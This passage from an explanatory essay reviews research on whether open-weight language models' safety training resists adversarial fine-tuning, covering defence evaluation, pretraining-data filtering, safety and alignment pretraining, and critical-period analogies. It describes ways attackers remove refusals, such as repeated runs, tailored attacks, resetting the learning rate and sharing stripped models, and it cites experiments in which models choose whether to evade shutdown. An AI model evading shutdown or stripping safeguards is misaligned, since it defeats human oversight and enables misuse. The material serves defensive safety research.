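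Because an adversary can keep trying, the tester should search over training settings and repeat runs. If an attack succeeds one time in five, five independent runs will all fail about a third of the time. Searching also introduces bias, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck. Running the same search on the undefended model keeps the comparison fair, and retesting the highest-scoring version on new questions would show how much of its score was luck. Qi and colleagues also recommend attacks designed for the particular defence. General-purpose attacks can expose a weak defence, but a defence that survives them may still fail against a tailored attack.

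Finally, testers should measure safety throughout the attack and continue past the point the defence was designed for. Dahlgren and Muhamed found that models sometimes recovered temporarily before getting worse again, so a single badly timed measurement could mislead. *A Few Steps Further* recommends attacking an undefended model in the same way for comparison. Comparing the two curves shows how much extra training the defence requires of an attacker and how long its advantage lasts.

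Few developers report any such test. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten of the most-downloaded language model families released in 2025. None of it mentioned training for tamper resistance, and only OpenAI's gpt-oss came with a study of tampering. Developers may have done work they did not publish. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI found that adversarially fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss did not reach its thresholds for high capability. This is evidence about how dangerous the model could become, but it does not show that its refusals were hard to remove. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says developers should treat worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning as necessary before releasing a model's weights.

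### Is partial resistance worth having?

A safeguard can be useful even if it can be broken. Despite their criticisms, Qi and colleagues say that resistance to weaker threats would still be progress, for example if it stopped harmless fine-tuning from weakening a model's refusals. They add that existing defences may make attacks harder in some cases. Some people who would misuse a model have little skill or patience, and a defence that withstands only weak attacks might be enough to stop them.

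*Token Buncher* (2025) estimates that turning a model straight out of pretraining into a harmful assistant takes between 500 and 2,560 GPU-hours, about 270 to 1,400 times as much as the harmful fine-tuning in its own experiments. If a developer could make a safety-trained model impossible to corrupt, an adversary who wanted a harmful version might have to start from a pretrained model instead. The estimate therefore gives an idea of how much computation a much better defence could add to an attack.

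The value of a defence against fine-tuning depends partly on what other models an adversary can download. Many developers publish the pretrained version of a model alongside the safety-trained one, so an adversary could start from the pretrained version even if the safety-trained one were perfectly protected. An adversary could also choose another model of similar ability with no special protection.

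A stronger objection is that only one person has to remove the safeguard and share the altered model. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight language models specifically to disable safeguards. If a defence raises the cost of removal from \$50 to \$5,000 and 10,000 people download the altered model, the cost per user is 50 cents. The least skilled users, whom the defence was most likely to stop, can get the model without doing any training themselves.

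Delay is less useful for open-weight models than for safes. Fifteen minutes of resistance helps when an alarm has gone off and a guard is on the way, and opening one safe does not open the others. Nobody interrupts an adversary who is training a downloaded model at home, and others can copy a successful attack. Delay is more useful in hosted fine-tuning, where a provider can notice a suspicious customer and stop the training.

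For published weights, partial resistance is most useful against accidental loss of safeguards, because an honest user who fine-tunes a model for work has no reason to look for a version without them. To deter deliberate misuse, a defence would have to make removing the safeguards require something scarcer than computing power. Good training data might be scarce enough in some dangerous technical fields, but Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much of an obstacle this would be. Scarce data is unlikely to protect refusals, since the model already has the knowledge and an adversary only has to train it to answer.

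## Safety built in during pretraining

Ordinary safety training happens after a model has learned most of what it will know. Developers can instead change the pretraining data, so that safety depends less on protecting what the model learned last. They can leave out dangerous knowledge or add examples of safe behaviour.

### Leaving knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained language models from scratch after removing text about one dangerous area of biology. Their filter first flagged documents that contained enough terms from a list, fewer than 10% of the total. A small text classifier then judged the flagged documents. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining documents. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and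 trained on 550 billion tokens, with acceptable text replacing what the filter removed.

The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. They did much worse on questions about the missing subject, and no better than guessing in the harder of two question formats.

The team then fine-tuned the models on text about that subject. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of training, over ten times as much as the best earlier defences withstood. Developers add those defences after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not raise the filtered models' scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a finished model's internal activity when it processes dangerous text. TAR and representation noising had failed a similar check, so this result is good evidence that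 the filtered models really lacked knowledge of the subject.

The resistance is modest in absolute terms, because 300 million tokens are less than a thousandth of the pretraining data and extra training steps cost little. O'Brien and colleagues think good data may be the real obstacle. The fairly harmless research collection they used, together with its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble. The need for such data would deter many people, but not a well-funded group.

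It is also unclear how far the result extends. The models were weak by current standards, and the tests measured factual knowledge, not the ability to use it dangerously. Casper and colleagues report that filtering was ineffective in one experiment with OpenAI's gpt-oss. They say developers disclose too little about their filtering for precise comparisons, and they leave open whether a more capable model could work out dangerous facts from the harmless text that remains.

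The missing knowledge can also come from outside the model. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models used it well. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, so it complements filtering, but no defence withstood such passages combined with fine-tuning. A model with a search tool could find the passages itself, although O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same tool without the model.

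### Missing knowledge and learned tendencies

*Deep Ignorance* is the strongest result so far on tamper resistance, but it is not an example of a protected memory. Consolidation preserves what an animal has learned, while a model trained on filtered data has learned little or nothing about the filtered subject. An adversary therefore has little or nothing to recover and has to teach the subject from the beginning, which takes more work the more there is to teach.

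A safety disposition, by contrast, has to survive in a model that still has the abilities it restrains. An adversary can remove it with one general change, from refusing requests of all kinds to answering them. Only this second problem, preserving a disposition, resembles the one that synaptic consolidation addresses.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the difference also determines what filtering can keep a model from learning. Precise technical facts come from a small share of documents, which a developer can find and remove. A willingness to help with harmful requests doesn't depend on any particular fact, so a model could acquire it from almost any text in which people answer questions. Casper and colleagues conclude similarly from the wider literature that filtering out a whole scientific field seems to give durable protection, while filtering aimed at toxicity, refusals or very narrow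 scientific topics does not.

### Teaching safe behaviour in pretraining

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried to teach the disposition itself. They scored web text for harmfulness and rewrote much of the harmful text to explain its dangers. They turned the worst of it into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request, and then turned those conversations into moral lessons. After pretraining, each of their 1.7-billion-weight models received conventional safety training and was then fine-tuned on harmless maths problems. The table gives the harmful-response rate after this fine-tuning.

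| Pretraining data | Harmful-response rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Unaltered web text | 38.8 |
| Only the safest text | 43.8 |
| Safest text plus rewritten harmful text | 33.6 |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1 |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0 |

Removing harmful text on its own made the model slightly less safe, whereas *Deep Ignorance* might lead one to expect the opposite. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model never trained on harmful text does not learn how to respond to it. This fits the distinction between knowledge and tendencies, because a model may need to recognise a harmful request before it can refuse it.

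Their best result, a rate of about 8%, came from also inserting a special tag throughout harmful passages during pretraining. During generation, a modified search procedure can then discard continuations that the model predicts will be followed by the tag. Using the tag only in the later safety training left the rate at about 30%. The same lesson therefore seems to last better when a model learns it in pretraining, although pretraining probably also included far more tagged text. Anyone who downloads the model can generate text without the search procedure, so the 20% may better indicate how safe the weights themselves are.

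Fine-tuning on maths problems is a mild test. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned several of Maini and colleagues' models more aggressively and found that those pretrained on filtered data did not consistently resist the fine-tuning better than those pretrained on unfiltered data.

A larger experiment also had mixed results. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) studied how models with 6.9 billion weights choose between two actions in imagined situations, such as accepting a shutdown or evading it. Adding invented documents about well-behaved AI systems, amounting to about 1% of the pretraining data, reduced the share of bad choices from 45% to 9%. On a second set of questions, which the documents had not covered, the share fell from 40% to 6%. The benefit persisted after conventional safety training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained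 on the added documents chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

Tice and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 728 million tokens of harmless material, more than twice the amount of text in the *Deep Ignorance* attacks. Whatever the pretraining data had been, the rates hardly moved, and there was no sign of the elasticity that Ji and colleagues describe. The altered model remained safer because it had started safer, so the experiment does not show that pretraining made its disposition harder to change.

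The method failed a harder test, in which the team fine-tuned the models on narrow collections of subtly harmful advice. All the models began to behave badly on unrelated questions too, and no kind of pretraining gave consistently better protection. Tice and colleagues conclude that their method gives no meaningful resistance to this kind of training. Pretraining can evidently improve a model's disposition without making the improvement resistant to tampering.

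### Does it matter when safety training starts?

If early lessons were especially durable, a developer should introduce safety as soon as possible. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, using the materials from *Safety Pretraining*. They pretrained models on 600 billion tokens and introduced the rewritten text and refusals at the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. Until then, each model saw only text rated as safe. All the models then received the same safety training and the same fine-tuning on maths.

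With ordinary text generation, the models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest before the maths training, and a start at about 20% held up best after it. Starting at once was best only with the search procedure that uses the harmfulness tag. An early start also made it easier to tell harmful from harmless text from a model's internal activity, so the models that distinguished the two most clearly were not always the safest. Average scores on general tests ranged only from 35.6% to 37.2%.

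Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need a stable grasp of language before it can learn from safety material. But their experiment varies both the amount of safety material and its timing. A model that started on this material 60% of the way through pretraining had 240 billion tokens left, half as many as one that started at 20%. They argue that timing must also matter because more safety material did not consistently make the models safer. That is a fair argument, but starting in the middle could also work best by balancing the benefit of more material against the benefit of more recent material.

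Tice and colleagues' results also count against a special role for early training. After safety training, models that had seen the invented documents throughout pretraining made bad choices 13.2% of the time. Models that had seen about a tenth as many of the documents, all in the final 1% of pretraining, did so 15.2% of the time. Developers can therefore improve an existing model without starting again. A more decisive experiment, which none of these teams ran, would give each model the same amount of safety material at a different time and then fine-tune all of them on both harmful and harmless data.

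### Critical periods in brains and image networks

Biology offers a strong precedent for the idea that early lessons last. A critical period is a stretch of early life in which experience shapes a circuit that later becomes hard to change. A kitten with one eye closed during this period can end up with poor vision in that eye even after it opens. Cataracts can cause the same kind of lasting damage in children, and surgery helps less the longer the cataract has been present. Biologists usually attribute the end of a critical period to chemical changes that reduce plasticity as an animal matures. The perineuronal nets that help make a mouse's fears permanent also form at a particular age.

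Artificial networks have no such chemistry, but some show a similar effect. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) trained a network to recognise objects in blurred images, then trained it for 160 passes through clear ones. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes, the network never fully recovered, and its final error rate could be three times the normal one. A temporary blur later in training did little or no harm. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) found the effect in much simpler networks and reports that it grows with the number of layers. Early learning can therefore become hard to change without any mechanism designed to protect it.

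However, early training seems to fix in place only the detection of basic features. When Achille and colleagues turned the early images upside down or shuffled their labels, the network recovered completely once they corrected the problem. Adults can likewise adapt to goggles that invert their view. A refusal is more like a label than like the detection of an edge, because it depends on the model having already understood the request. If the comparison holds, early training would not fix refusals in place.

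The hardening is also partly reversible. *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (Pawlak, 2025) reproduced the blurred-image experiment, then reset the learning rate, which normally shrinks during training, to its original value when the clear images began. This almost closed the gap. Achille and colleagues had also found a critical period with a constant learning rate, so the shrinking rate is not the whole cause. But an adversary could also reset the learning rate before fine-tuning.

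Nothing suggests that the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* had lost the ability to learn the missing subject, as a kitten deprived of early vision loses the ability to learn to see. They had a lot to learn, which is a different obstacle. In the image experiments, Achille and colleagues found that replacing the early images with pure noise did less lasting harm than blurring them. The network learned nothing about real images from the noise, but it wrongly learned from the blurred images that real ones have no fine detail. By analogy, training a model on false information about a subject might block later learning better than leaving the subject out. O'Brien and colleagues added false documents about the dangerous subject and found no convincing benefit over filtering alone. However, they added these documents only in the last stage of pretraining, so the experiment does not test whether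 falsehoods learned early would resist later training.

### Lost first languages

Language is a closer comparison, because people also seem to have a critical period for it. Adults who emigrate seldom forget their first language, but children can. Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, cite Korean-born adoptees in France who no longer recognised Korean, though some had lived in Korea for as long as eight years.

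Constantinescu and colleagues trained small language models on one language and then switched them to another. The models forgot almost everything about the first, and training eight times as long before the switch did not prevent this. Only adding an EWC penalty at the switch produced something like a human critical period. The models then retained some of the first language but learned the second much less well, and more training did not overcome the limit the penalty imposed. Here too, the protection depended on the later training program, which had to include the penalty.

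Longer pretraining may even make a model more fragile. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that after longer pretraining, later changes to a model's weights can do more damage to its abilities. Such a model might be harder to adapt, but that is no reason to expect its refusals to survive fine-tuning.

Early experience can leave a trace after the behaviour has gone. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained speech-recognition models on one language and switched them abruptly to another, imitating international adoption. In one example, a model that moved from German to French soon predicted German text from speech no better than from scrambled sound. Yet traces of the first language persisted in the lowest four of its twelve layers, which process basic features of sound. Models with such traces relearned their lost language 14%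 faster than models that had never heard it, and the advantage disappeared when the team replaced the lowest layers. The traces were strongest after a moderate amount of early training. Human adoptees similarly relearn the sounds of their first language unusually quickly but have no advantage in its grammar.

The models in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* also relearned safety faster the second time, but none of the experiments on safety in pretraining tested for a similar trace. Even if one exists, it would not stop an adversary, who has no reason to teach the model to refuse again.
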